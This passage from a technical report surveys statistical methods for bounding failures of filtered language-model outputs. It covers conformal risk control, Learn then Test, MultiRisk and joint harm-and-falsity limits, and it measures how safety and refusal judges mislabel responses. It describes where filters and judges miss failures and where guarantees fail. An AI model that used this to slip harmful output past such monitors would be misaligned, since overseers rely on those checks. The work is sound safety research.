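With a 90% target, MACI kept 50% of claims on the same medical benchmark, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's. On biographies, the figures were 25%, 11% and 1%. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain over the 2024 method, because Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of medical claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring. The gain was small on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, where MACI kept 15% and the 2024 method kept 13%.

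Cherian and colleagues extend claim filtering to other losses, such as toxicity, provided that removing claims never increases the loss and an empty answer has zero loss. Factual accuracy meets the first condition because deleting a claim cannot make another claim false. Harm may not meet it, since some claims make an answer safer. For example, if an answer gives a drug dose and then warns against combining the drug with alcohol, deleting the warning makes the answer more dangerous. Blocking whole responses is therefore safer than editing them when a joint limit covers both harm and false claims.

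*C-SafeGen* (2026) filters individual claims for harm while the model is still writing, and gives a conformal bound on the remaining safety risk. It treats safety as a single risk, so it does not address joint failures.

### A joint filter for generated code

The closest existing test of a joint filter comes from programming, where code can pass all its tests and still contain a known security flaw. *Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk* presents joint-CRC, which applies conformal risk control to what the paper calls "silent" failures. These occur when the system accepts code that fails a test or triggers a static analyser, a program that scans code for vulnerable patterns without running it. In this report's terms, this is any-failure on two dimensions.

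For each problem, joint-CRC samples eight candidate programs and groups them by whether they pass the tests and the security scan. It accepts an answer only if the largest group of good candidates reaches a size set by conformal risk control. The experiment used two code-generating models and thirteen prompts, each asking for a single function associated with a known type of security weakness.

| Method | Result |
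|---|---|
| Take the first program | 42% bad code accepted |
| Take the first program if it passes the Semgrep security scanner | 26% bad code accepted |
| Conformal control of security alone | 34% bad code accepted, none of it with a security failure |
| joint-CRC | No bad code accepted; correct and clean code accepted in 82.6% of cases (±1.4) |

The security-only result shows that controlling one type of failure does not control how often code fails at least one check. None of the code this method accepted failed the security scan, so all of the bad code it accepted must have failed a test. This finding does not apply to a limit on failing both checks at once, because code that passes the security scan cannot fail both.

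Thirteen prompts can demonstrate this but are far too few to certify a low failure rate. If each prompt is one independent trial, no failures in 13 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 20.6% on the failure rate. Treating the two models' results as separate trials would lower the bound to 10.9%, but the models share prompts, so the trials are not independent. A 1% limit would need 299 independent prompts without a failure. With 13 calibration prompts, the smallest usable α is about 7%.

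The absence of failures is also partly to be expected, because Joint-CRC accepts code based on its tests and security scan, and the same checks appear to define failure. The paper acknowledges that it controls only the failures these checks can detect, and that measuring other errors would require separate tests. *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) generates unit tests automatically to judge whether code is correct, but its guarantee covers only correctness.

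### Failures per request and per released response

The joint loss bounds failures as a share of all requests, including those the filter blocks. If the filter releases only 20% of responses, a joint failure rate of 0.5% across all requests means 2.5% of the released responses are joint failures. Users who receive an answer usually care about the rate among released responses.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the first quantity marginal deployment risk and the second, averaged over a batch of cases, selective deployment risk. They recommend the marginal version when total harm must stay under a fixed limit, and the selective version when every released output should come from a low-risk group. For example, a hospital that can tolerate five bad reports a day needs to limit marginal risk, but it needs to limit selective risk if doctors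 are to trust each report they receive.

For the marginal version, their method uses the calibration data to compute an e-value for each new case. This is a non-negative number E, built so that the expected value of E times the unknown loss L is at most 1. The system releases the response if E is at least 1/α and blocks it otherwise. The loss is at most αLE for a released response and zero for a blocked one, so the expected loss is at most α. For the selective version, they combine the e-values of a batch using a procedure from multiple testing.

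Controlling the failure rate among released responses requires a different method because this rate is not monotone in the filter's strictness. Suppose a filter releases 100 responses, five of which are failures. If a stricter setting blocks 20 good responses and no bad ones, the failure rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the usual conformal risk control theorem cannot be applied directly to this rate, and instead gives a guarantee that holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

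The guarantee itself can fail. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with independent data in which an existing method exceeds its target. The method picks the most lenient threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration set. The paper also provides a corrected version for finite samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives guarantees that depend on how much one extra case can change the result.

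### How much a filter has to block

Some targets require even a perfect filter to block many responses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share a filter must block to meet a limit on the failure rate among released responses. Let μ be the failure rate without a filter, p the share of responses the filter releases, and α the highest acceptable failure rate among released responses.

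1. Released failures make up at most αp of all requests.

2. Blocked failures make up at most 1 − p, because the filter blocks only that share of responses.

3. Every failure is either released or blocked, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

4. Rearranging gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With μ = 24% and α = 10%, the filter must block at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of responses. Without a filter, 240 of 1,000 requests would fail. Blocking 140 of those failures would leave 100 among 860 released responses, a failure rate of 11.6%. The filter has to block 156 to bring the rate below 10%. If the 10% limit applied to all requests instead of released responses, blocking 140 failures would be enough.

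This minimum assumes a filter that blocks only failures. It can be very low for joint failures. For example, reducing the joint failure rate from 2% to 0.5% of released responses requires blocking at least 1.5% of responses. A real filter will block more, because some good responses score worse than some bad ones. If the confidence score is unrelated to failure, the failure rate among released responses stays at 2% at every threshold, so the filter can meet the target only by releasing nothing. A limit on failures per request is easier to meet with such a score, because blocking three-quarters of responses at random also removes three-quarters of the failures.

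Kotte tested how often certification succeeds, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names from text, answering questions, classifying inputs and producing structured data in JSON. The 716 configurations combined these models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and four targets α from 5% to 20%. A configuration was certified if the method found a threshold at which, with 90% confidence, the expected loss among released outputs was at most α.

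| Method for bounding the loss | Configurations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound, which uses only the range of the loss | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses its observed variance | 72 (10.1%) |
| e-CRC, which uses a betting argument | 80 (11.2%) |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of 409 e-CRC certificates failed, well within the 10% that the confidence level allows. However, e-CRC certified only 80 of the 716 configurations. These included 72 of the 88 in which the loss varied little, but only 8 of the other 628.

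The main obstacle was the models' high failure rates. The average loss ranged from 3.3% on JSON to 80.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With a 10% target, any valid filter would have to block at least 78.2% of answers to those queries. More lenient targets helped somewhat, but even at 40%, the best method certified only 28% of configurations for name extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for classification.

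These results do not predict how often a team could certify a limit on joint failures, because the models tested are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026 and each test used a single loss. A given limit should be easier to certify for a stronger model, which starts with a lower μ, and for a joint event such as an output being both harmful and false, which is never more common than either failure alone. But the targets for joint events are also much lower, and a team with enough labels to certify a 10% limit may have far too few to certify a 0.1% limit.

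### When blocking a request is itself a failure

So far, a blocked response has counted as zero loss. That is wrong if the team also cares about wrongful refusal, because blocking the response to a legitimate request leaves the user without an answer. Tightening the filter then reduces one loss and increases another.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are legitimate, and the model itself wrongly refuses 50 of them. To keep the counts separate, assume all 20 harmful and false responses answer requests the model should have refused. The filter settings below are hypothetical.

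| Filter | Released responses that are harmful and false | Legitimate requests refused or blocked | Requests with either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Lenient | 9 | 54 | 63 |
| Strict | 4 | 95 | 99 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The total in the last column falls at first and then rises, so step 3 of the proof fails. The rule also loses its usual fallback of blocking everything when no other setting meets the target, because blocking everything here has a failure rate of 80%.

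Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues suggest handling nearly monotone losses by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. This does not help here because every legitimate request counts as a failure at the strictest setting, so the new loss would be 1 for all 800 legitimate requests at every setting.

The loss stops being monotone only when blocking a response can cause a failure on its own, as when the joint event is harmful content or a wrongful refusal. If the event requires both, a fully blocked response cannot qualify, because the user sees no harmful content. The loss then still falls as the filter gets stricter.

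Blocking harmful and false responses may not reduce total failures if those responses can also follow legitimate requests. For example, if a parent asks about a child's medicine and the filter blocks a dangerous answer, the parent receives nothing. This is safer than giving the dangerous advice, but it still counts as a failure that only a better answer would remove.

The team could instead set a separate limit for each loss. In the table, the strict filter meets a limit of 0.5% on harmful and false responses, and the lenient one meets a limit of 8% on wrongful refusals, but neither filter meets both limits. An intermediate setting might meet both if the confidence score separates good responses from bad ones well enough.

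## Controlling several risks with several thresholds

If no single filter meets every limit, a team can try several filters with separate thresholds, such as one classifier for harmful content and another for unsupported claims. A setting is then one combination of thresholds, so ten candidate thresholds for each of these two classifiers give 100 settings. The team wants a setting that keeps every risk within its limit.

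The problem is easy if one parameter controls how strict the system is and no risk rises with strictness. The team can apply the single-threshold rule to each risk and use the strictest of the resulting thresholds. Each risk's expected loss is then no higher than it would be at its own threshold, so every limit holds. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, note that conformal risk control already handles this case, even with infinitely many risks. But wrongful refusals become more common as filters get stricter, so limiting them requires a different method.

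### Testing one setting against every limit

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the null hypothesis is that at least one risk exceeds its limit. The team keeps a setting only if a test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis.

1. Before looking at the calibration data, the team lists the candidate settings and gives each of d risks a limit, α₁, …, α_d.

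2. For each setting and each risk, it computes a p-value. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the setting has k failures in n independent cases, the p-value for risk l is the probability of k or fewer failures when the true failure rate is α_l.

3. The largest of the d p-values becomes the p-value of the setting.

4. A multiple-testing rule decides which settings to certify, so that the probability of certifying any setting that breaks a limit is at most δ.

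The largest p-value is valid whichever limit a setting breaks. For example, if a setting breaks its limit on false claims, its p-value for false claims falls below δ with probability at most δ. The largest p-value can't be smaller than that one, so it also falls below δ with probability at most δ. The team therefore doesn't have to divide δ by the number of risks or assume anything about how the risks depend on one another.

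Suppose the team applies one setting of its filters to 1,000 calibration requests. All the rates below are shares of all requests.

| Risk | Limit | Failures in 1,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released response contains harmful content | 1% | 3 | 0.010 |
| Legitimate request refused or blocked | 8% | 60 | 0.009 |
| Released response contains a false claim | 10% | 85 | 0.061 |

The setting's p-value is 0.061. If δ is 10% and this is the only setting the team tests, it passes. If δ is 5%, it fails because of false claims, even though all three observed rates are below their limits.

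Testing more settings makes certification harder. The simplest multiple-testing rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings and δ = 10%, each setting needs a p-value of at most 0.005. This setting would then pass only if it had at most 2 harmful responses, 58 refused or blocked requests and 75 false claims.

With probability at least 1−δ, every certified setting meets every limit. The team can therefore pick any of them, such as the one that blocks the fewest requests in the same calibration data. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

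### Choosing which settings to test first

The Bonferroni correction gives hopeless settings as much of the error budget as promising ones. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this waste. The team orders the settings before looking at the test data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. Let s be the first setting in the order that breaks a limit. The procedure must certify s before it can certify any other bad setting, so the probability that it certifies any bad setting is at most δ, however many settings come after s.

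Kotte notes that this guarantee doesn't require the risk to be monotone, although monotonicity makes the procedure more likely to find good settings. The testing order matters a lot when risks conflict. If the team starts with the strictest filters, the first setting will probably refuse too many legitimate requests, and testing will stop immediately. The team can instead start at several points and divide δ among them. It can also use graphical testing, in which each setting begins with a share of δ that moves to its neighbours once the setting is certified.

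Angelopoulos and colleagues tried graphical testing on an image classifier with two thresholds. One flagged images that looked unlike the training data, and the other set the size of the prediction set for the remaining images. They limited false flags to 5% and missed labels to 1%, with δ = 10%, and searched about a million settings using 8,000 calibration images. One graphical procedure broke the limits in about 10% of 1,000 random data splits, very close to the rate that δ allows.

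A good order is harder to guess when there are more thresholds. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) learn the order from part of the calibration data.

1. They split the calibration set in two.

2. On the first part, they find the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on all objectives. The objectives include the risks with limits and any other quantity the team wants to minimise, such as cost.

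3. They order these settings by their p-values on the first part, smallest first.

4. They run fixed-sequence testing on the second part, which played no role in choosing the order.

The Pareto Testing experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, with three thresholds for skipping parts of its computation and a grid of 6,480 threshold settings. With δ = 10%, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.000015 for each setting. For a 1% limit on a yes-or-no loss, a setting would need at least 1,103 calibration cases without a failure to pass, compared with 230 for a single test. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing used the least computation of the methods with a guarantee. Methods that skipped the correction broke the accuracy limit in more than 10% of trials.

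They also set separate limits on the loss of average accuracy and the loss of accuracy on the worst class. When the limit on average accuracy was strict, it determined the result, and the worst-class loss stayed below its limit. As they relaxed the average-accuracy limit, the worst-class limit began to determine the result instead. Similarly, a safety team should expect one or two of its limits to determine which settings pass.

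### Separate limits do not control co-occurrence

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues describe their guarantee as simultaneous control, meaning that the chosen setting meets all its limits at once. The guarantee covers several failure rates but does not specify how often the failures occur in the same response.

If the separate failure rates have limits α₁, …, α_d, the Fréchet bounds guarantee only that the any-failure rate is at most the sum of the limits and the all-failure rate is at most the smallest limit. With the limits in the example, up to 19% of requests could end in at least one failure and up to 1% in all three. Up to 1% of responses could be both harmful and false. If the team considers that too high, it can tighten the limit on one of the two failures or treat the combination as a separate risk with its own limit.

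The second option can be much easier to certify. Suppose the team wants to limit responses that are both harmful and false to 0.5% of requests, and one of the three harmful responses in the example also contains a false claim. One joint failure in 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.040 against that limit. Adding the joint failure rate as a fourth risk leaves the setting's p-value at 0.061, so the setting still passes at δ = 10%. If the team instead lowered the limit on all harmful content to 0.5%, the three harmful responses would give a p-value of 0.26, and the setting would fail.

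A joint limit still needs enough data. With a limit of 0.1%, the team would need 2,302 cases without a joint failure to get a p-value below 0.10.

Learn then Test can control the risk of any combination of failures, provided that graders label every dimension of each response. In a system where stricter filters cause wrongful refusals, it can also control the risk of any-failure (at least one failure occurring), which joint-CRC controls for generated code. Separate limits for each type of failure are still worthwhile if each matters by itself.

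### MultiRisk and the cost of intervening

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of the filters, which Learn then Test ignores, to set several thresholds without a multiple-testing correction. It puts m filters in order of priority. Filter j has a score S_j and a threshold λ_j, and the first filter whose score exceeds its threshold decides what happens to the response. For example, the system might refuse if a response looks unsafe and add a warning if it looks uncertain. If no score exceeds its threshold, the user gets the original response. Here a higher threshold makes a filter more lenient.

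Each intervention has a cost V_j, and the loss for filter j is

L_j = V_j if S₁ ≤ λ₁, …, S_{j−1} ≤ λ_{j−1} and S_j > λ_j, and 0 otherwise.

The team sets a budget β_j for the expected value of each loss L_j. Raising the threshold λ_j lowers L_j because filter j triggers less often, but raising an earlier threshold can increase L_j because more responses reach filter j. The method therefore sets the thresholds in order, making each filter as strict as its budget allows.

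1. Choose the lowest λ₁ at which the first filter's calibration costs, plus one maximum cost for the unseen case, add up to at most β₁(n+1). This is ordinary conformal risk control.

2. Repeat the calculation with a slightly smaller budget, β₁ − (V₁max − V₁min)/(n+1), where V₁max and V₁min are the highest and lowest possible costs. This gives a threshold that is at least as lenient, which the method uses only in the next step.

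3. Choose the lowest λ₂ that keeps the second filter within β₂, with the same allowance for the unseen case, as if the first filter used the more lenient threshold from step 2.

Step 2 is needed because the first threshold depends on the n calibration cases but not on the new one, so the new case's second loss is not exchangeable with the others. Calculating with a more lenient first filter overestimates how many responses reach the second filter, and Joshi and colleagues prove that this margin is enough to compensate for the lost exchangeability. If the data are exchangeable and the budgets are feasible, every expected loss is within its budget.

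The drawback is that some of the budget goes unused, and the unused amount grows with each filter. With three filters, n calibration cases and all costs between 0.5 and 1, the theorem allows the expected losses to fall short of their budgets by up to 1.5/(n+1), 5.5/(n+1) and 17.5/(n+1), respectively. For 500 calibration cases, the last figure is about 0.035. These bounds require further conditions, including continuous scores.

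Leaving out the corrections can be much worse when large costs are rare. In a simulation with 20 calibration cases, the second filter's cost was 90 in 1% of cases and at most 1 otherwise, so most calibration sets contained no such case. A simpler version of MultiRisk that used plain averages had an expected cost of 0.67 against a budget of 0.23. MultiRisk itself set the threshold so high that the filter never triggered.

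Sequential conformal risk control (Andéol et al., 2025) is an older method that also sets its thresholds in stages. According to Joshi et al., it was designed for three risks. The first depends on one threshold, and the other two each depend on that threshold and one more. The method requires that no risk rise when any of its thresholds increases. MultiRisk allows an increase in one threshold to raise the next filter's loss, and it works with any number of filters.

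Neither the budgets nor the theorem limits harm in the text that users receive. Suppose two safety filters have budgets of 5% and 3%, and each refusal counts as 1 against its filter's budget. The filters then refuse at most 8% of requests on average, so if 20% of the model's responses are harmful, at least 12% of requests still end in a harmful response. A team could have MultiRisk minimise a score that counts each harmful response released as 1 and everything else released as 0. Under further conditions, MultiRisk would then come close to the lowest rate of released harmful responses possible within the refusal budgets, but it would not guarantee any particular rate.

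The losses don't measure co-occurrence either. If a response scores high on both safety filters, only the first triggers, and the second records no loss.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. The first filter averaged the probabilities that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, assigned to violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. The second did the same for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations. The third used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text was under the model that wrote it. All three filters replaced the answer with the same short refusal, and the penalty was the refusal's unhelpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model.

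The results are averages over ten random splits, each with 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. Both MultiRisk and its simpler version kept the three costs close to their budgets. They also had a lower total cost for the released answers than three versions of Learn then Test. That total counts a blocked answer as zero, so blocking more answers lowers it. The lower total shows that MultiRisk used its refusal budgets efficiently, but it does not show that the released answers were safer.

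The comparison also favours MultiRisk. Learn then Test used the Bonferroni correction, the least efficient of its standard options. To compare its high-confidence guarantee with MultiRisk's guarantee on average, the experiment gave Learn then Test smaller budgets. These budgets assume that the loss reaches its maximum whenever the high-confidence guarantee fails. If δ is 5% and MultiRisk's budget is 10% of the maximum loss, Learn then Test has a budget of only about 5.3%.

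### Trading one objective against another

A team may care about two objectives but need a guarantee on only one. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a Primary model that pursues one objective, such as helpfulness, with a more cautious Guardian, which can be another model or a person. For each prompt, the Primary scores a fixed list of possible answers, and the system keeps every answer whose score is within λ of the highest. If only one answer remains, the system returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the remaining answers.

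The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any answer on the full list minus its highest score among the answers that remain. A larger λ keeps more answers, so the loss never increases as λ grows. Conformal risk control can therefore choose λ, and the system uses the Primary's choice as often as the limit allows.

Overman and Bayati also tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF. They selected 3,552 prompts, each with two existing replies that had different severity labels on a scale from 0 to 3, and excluded prompts where annotators had marked the more helpful reply as the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the Primary, and the Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for evaluation.

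| Policy | More helpful reply chosen | Average excess severity | Prompts sent to Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 35.6% |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian only | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Average excess severity stayed below α at every level. At α = 0.30, the system chose the more helpful reply 3.7 percentage points more often than a random mixture of the two policies with the same average severity. The gain was modest, and the system was much less helpful than the Primary alone.

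The limit applies to average severity, not to a failure rate. An average of 0.30 could mean that 30% of the chosen replies are one level worse than the alternative, or that 10% are three levels worse. The Guardian also used human severity labels that would not exist for new replies, so a deployed system would need a person or a classifier to rate their severity.

In a second experiment, the two objectives were cost and accuracy on TruthfulQA. The cheaper model answered 55.9% of the questions correctly and the more expensive one 83.3%. When the loss of accuracy was limited to 10 percentage points, the combined system reached 76.6% at about two-thirds of the expensive model's cost. At the loosest limit, 25 points, the system did slightly worse than random routing at the same cost.

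Both experiments control one risk with one threshold. Neither limits the second objective, so the method can't guarantee, for instance, that wrongful refusals will stay below 8%.

### The price of non-monotone losses

Several methods published in 2026 control the average of non-monotone losses, such as the any-failure loss for harmful content and wrongful refusal, but they need more data or further assumptions.

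Angelopoulos bases the guarantee on stability, meaning how much the result changes when one case is left out. A reference rule chooses a setting using all n+1 cases, including the new one. If its expected loss is at most α − β, and choosing without a case raises the average loss on the omitted case by at most β, then the rule that uses only the n calibration cases has an expected loss of at most α. For a monotone loss, β is zero, which recovers ordinary conformal risk control.

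The size of β depends on the loss. For the error rate among released responses, it is

β = 2 max(α, 1−α) E[K]/(n+1),

where K is the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed. If K averages 5 and n is 999, β is 0.9 percentage points for a 10% limit, which is tolerable. For a 1% limit it is 0.99 points, which leaves almost nothing of the limit. Angelopoulos expects K to be small for models that rank their answers reasonably well, and suggests estimating its average by resampling the data. A team that does this relies on an estimate, which could be too low.

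Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead assume that the team chooses from a finite list of m settings. They analyse an example in which one setting never fails and each of the others fails on a random 20% of cases, independently of the rest. With 1,000 faulty settings, 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the usual rule has an expected loss of about 18.6%, because at least one faulty setting usually passes calibration by luck. With 100 faulty settings, the expected loss is 4.7%. With 999 calibration cases, it is practically zero even for 1,000 faulty settings, because the rule almost always chooses the safe one.

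For any loss between 0 and 1 and independent cases, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))).

To get back to the original limit, the team runs the rule with α − D as its target.

| Calibration cases | D with 100 settings | D with 200 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.56 points | 0.61 points |

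Adding settings only slightly increases the number of labelled cases needed, but a stricter limit increases it sharply. With 100 settings, the adjusted target is positive only if the team has more than about 31,700 labelled cases for a 1% limit, or about 3.2 million for a 0.1% limit. The monotone rule needs 99 cases for a 1% limit.

The bound requires this many cases partly because it uses only the range of the loss and ignores the low variance of rare failures. Aldirawi and colleagues also give versions that use the variance. They prove that the dependence on √(log m / n) is unavoidable for this selection rule, but the constant in their proof depends on α, so rare failures may require fewer cases than the table indicates. Learn then Test with exact binomial p-values can require far fewer. With 100 settings, a Bonferroni correction and δ = 5%, it can certify that a setting meets a 1% limit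 from 757 cases if the setting has no failures among them.

These methods also need a safe fallback. Angelopoulos's result for general losses assumes a setting with zero loss, while Aldirawi and colleagues require the last setting on the list to have an expected loss no higher than the target. If wrongful refusal counts as a failure, the team would need a fallback other than blocking everything, such as sending every request to a human reviewer, and would need evidence that this fallback meets the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from the safest setting, moves towards more aggressive ones and stops when the average loss, with an allowance for the new case, exceeds α.

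### Guarantees on average and with confidence

Learn then Test and Pareto Testing limit the risk of the deployed setting with confidence 1−δ. MultiRisk, Conformal Arbitrage and the methods for non-monotone losses limit the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets. The difference is larger with several risks. In the earlier example with a 0.5% limit, about 44% of calibration sets produced a filter that exceeded the limit. Three limits could all hold on average and each still be exceeded this often. Between 44% and 100% of calibration sets would then produce a filter that exceeded at least one limit, or about 82% if the violations were independent.

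The Fréchet bounds also apply to expected failure rates, because they hold for every calibration set and therefore on average. If the expected failure rates are at most 1%, 8% and 10%, the expected all-failure rate is at most 1%.

Neither type of guarantee implies the other at the same level. Let R be the true risk of the deployed setting, for a loss between 0 and 1. If R is at most α with probability 1−δ, its expected value could be as high as (1−δ)α + δ, which is 5.95% when α = 1% and δ = 5%. Conversely, if the expected value of R is at most α, then by Markov's inequality R exceeds a higher level t with probability at most α/t. To be 95% confident that R is at most 1%, a team could set α = 0.05% in a method that controls the average. The team would then need at least 1,999 calibration cases, whereas a single binomial test would need 299 cases without a failure.

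The methods also differ in how freely the team can choose a setting afterwards. With the stated confidence, every setting that Learn then Test certifies meets the limits, so the team can use the same data to choose among them. A rule that controls the average loss usually covers only the setting it selects. Bai and Ramdas extend similar freedom to average guarantees by using one e-value for each risk and each possible state of the world. A setting is allowed if each of its losses is at most the corresponding budget times the corresponding e-value. Any choice among the allowed settings then keeps every expected loss within its budget.

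This idea also recovers risk budget that conformal risk control leaves unused. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% limit, repeated adjustments raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and made the prediction sets 17% smaller. The guarantee still holds only on average.

A team that calibrates once and keeps the same filters for months should prefer a guarantee with confidence, because an unlucky calibration set would affect every request during that time. A guarantee on average better suits a company that calibrates separately for many customers and wants to limit total harm across them. The average guarantee also requires only exchangeable cases if the losses are monotone, whereas the standard p-values for Learn then Test assume independent cases.

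## Judges that mislabel failures

People can label a few thousand responses, but evaluations often need many more, so developers commonly use another language model or a trained classifier as the judge. The guarantees described so far then apply to the failures the judge reports, which can be much more or much less common than true failures.

### How errors change a single failure rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of good responses that it passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the judged rate p for a true failure rate θ:

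p = θq₁ + (1−θ)(1−q₀).

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 99%. Among 100,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good responses. The judged rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms. A model that never failed would still have a judged rate of 1%, so no number of judged responses could show that it meets a 0.1% limit.

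Missed failures make a bound too optimistic. If a judge raises no false alarms but flags only half of the true failures, a true rate of 0.2% looks like 0.1%. A team that sees no flags in 2,995 responses can then claim an upper limit of 0.2% on the true rate, not 0.1%. The judged rate p is at least θq₁, where θ is the judge's sensitivity and q₁ is the true rate, so dividing an upper bound on p by θ gives a valid upper bound on q₁, whatever the specificity. But the team has to know the sensitivity, and measuring it requires a collection of true failures.

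The same errors affect filters. In the earlier example with 999 calibration responses and a 0.5% limit, the filter could release at most four joint failures. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses at every confidence level, the filter has to block about half the responses of a flawless model. If the judge instead misses half of the joint failures at every confidence level and raises no false alarms, the 0.5% limit allows a true joint failure rate of 1%.

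### Errors on two dimensions at once

Suppose a judge labels both harmful content and false claims, with a false alarm rate of 1% on each. Among responses with neither problem, the two false alarms occur together in 0.01% if they are independent, and in 1%, the most that the Fréchet bounds allow, if the same responses trigger both.

Responses that fail on only one dimension add further errors, because a single false alarm makes the judge label them as joint failures. In the running example, 2% of responses are harmful and 10% contain false claims. The table shows how many of 100,000 responses the judge would label as both harmful and false if 0.1% truly are both and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on each dimension.

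| True status | Responses | Judged joint failures if errors are independent | Judged joint failures if false alarms on good responses always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and false | 100 | 81 | 81 |
| Harmful only | 1,900 | 17 | 17 |
| False claim only | 9,900 | 89 | 89 |
| Neither | 88,100 | 9 | 881 |
| Total | 100,000 | 196 | 1,068 |

Even with independent errors, the judged joint rate is about twice the true rate, mostly because some responses with false claims are correctly flagged for those claims but wrongly flagged for harm. If the false alarms for the two metrics are shared, the judged joint rate is more than ten times the true rate. Shared false alarms inflate the any-failure rate less than independent ones, because they affect 1% of good responses instead of 1.99%.

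Misses combine in a similar way. If the judge detects each failure in 90% of the responses that fail on both dimensions, it detects both failures in 81% of them when misses are independent, and in 80% to 90% when they are dependent. If it detects each in only 60%, it detects both in 20% to 60%, so the judged joint failure rate could be as low as a fifth of the true rate.

### Measured errors on harm, refusal and factuality

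Several recent papers compare judges with human labels. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested seven tools on responses to XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The safety classifier GuardReasoner-8B agreed best with the human labels. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) audited two judges on four models' responses to harmful requests. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that process audio, checked its judge's harm labels. The rates below are calculated from the papers' published counts or error rates.

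| Source and label | Human-labelled responses | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Words a Model Fears*, refusal | 2,250 | 95.9% | 5.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, refusal (primary judge) | 185 | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, unsafe help (primary judge) | 185 | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| *SARSteer*, harm | 500 | 98.4% | 13.7% |

These judges are fairly accurate, but their false alarm rates are all at least 35 times a 0.1% limit. Their sensitivities are also uncertain. The audit by Zhou and colleagues contained only 15 unsafe responses, and the primary judge caught 14 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99.8%.

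A weaker refusal detector can mislabel far more responses. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a rule-based screen checked against human reviewers flagged 36.5% of the 218,901 responses judged to be refusals as probably not genuine.

Factual errors can be harder to judge. Fiedler tested judges on answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and measured Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that carry no information. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. A team therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates for one model apply to another.

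Some errors come from asking a judge the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an AI agent was only reporting another agent's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when scored the same way, so a better model would not have fixed it.

Agreement between judges also varies by criterion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same responses on six criteria. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For English responses about violence and other overt harms, alpha was 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for safety. For automated decisions and advice in regulated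 fields such as finance, alpha for safety was −0.04. The judges still gave the same label about 74% of the time, because most of them labeled nearly every response safe.

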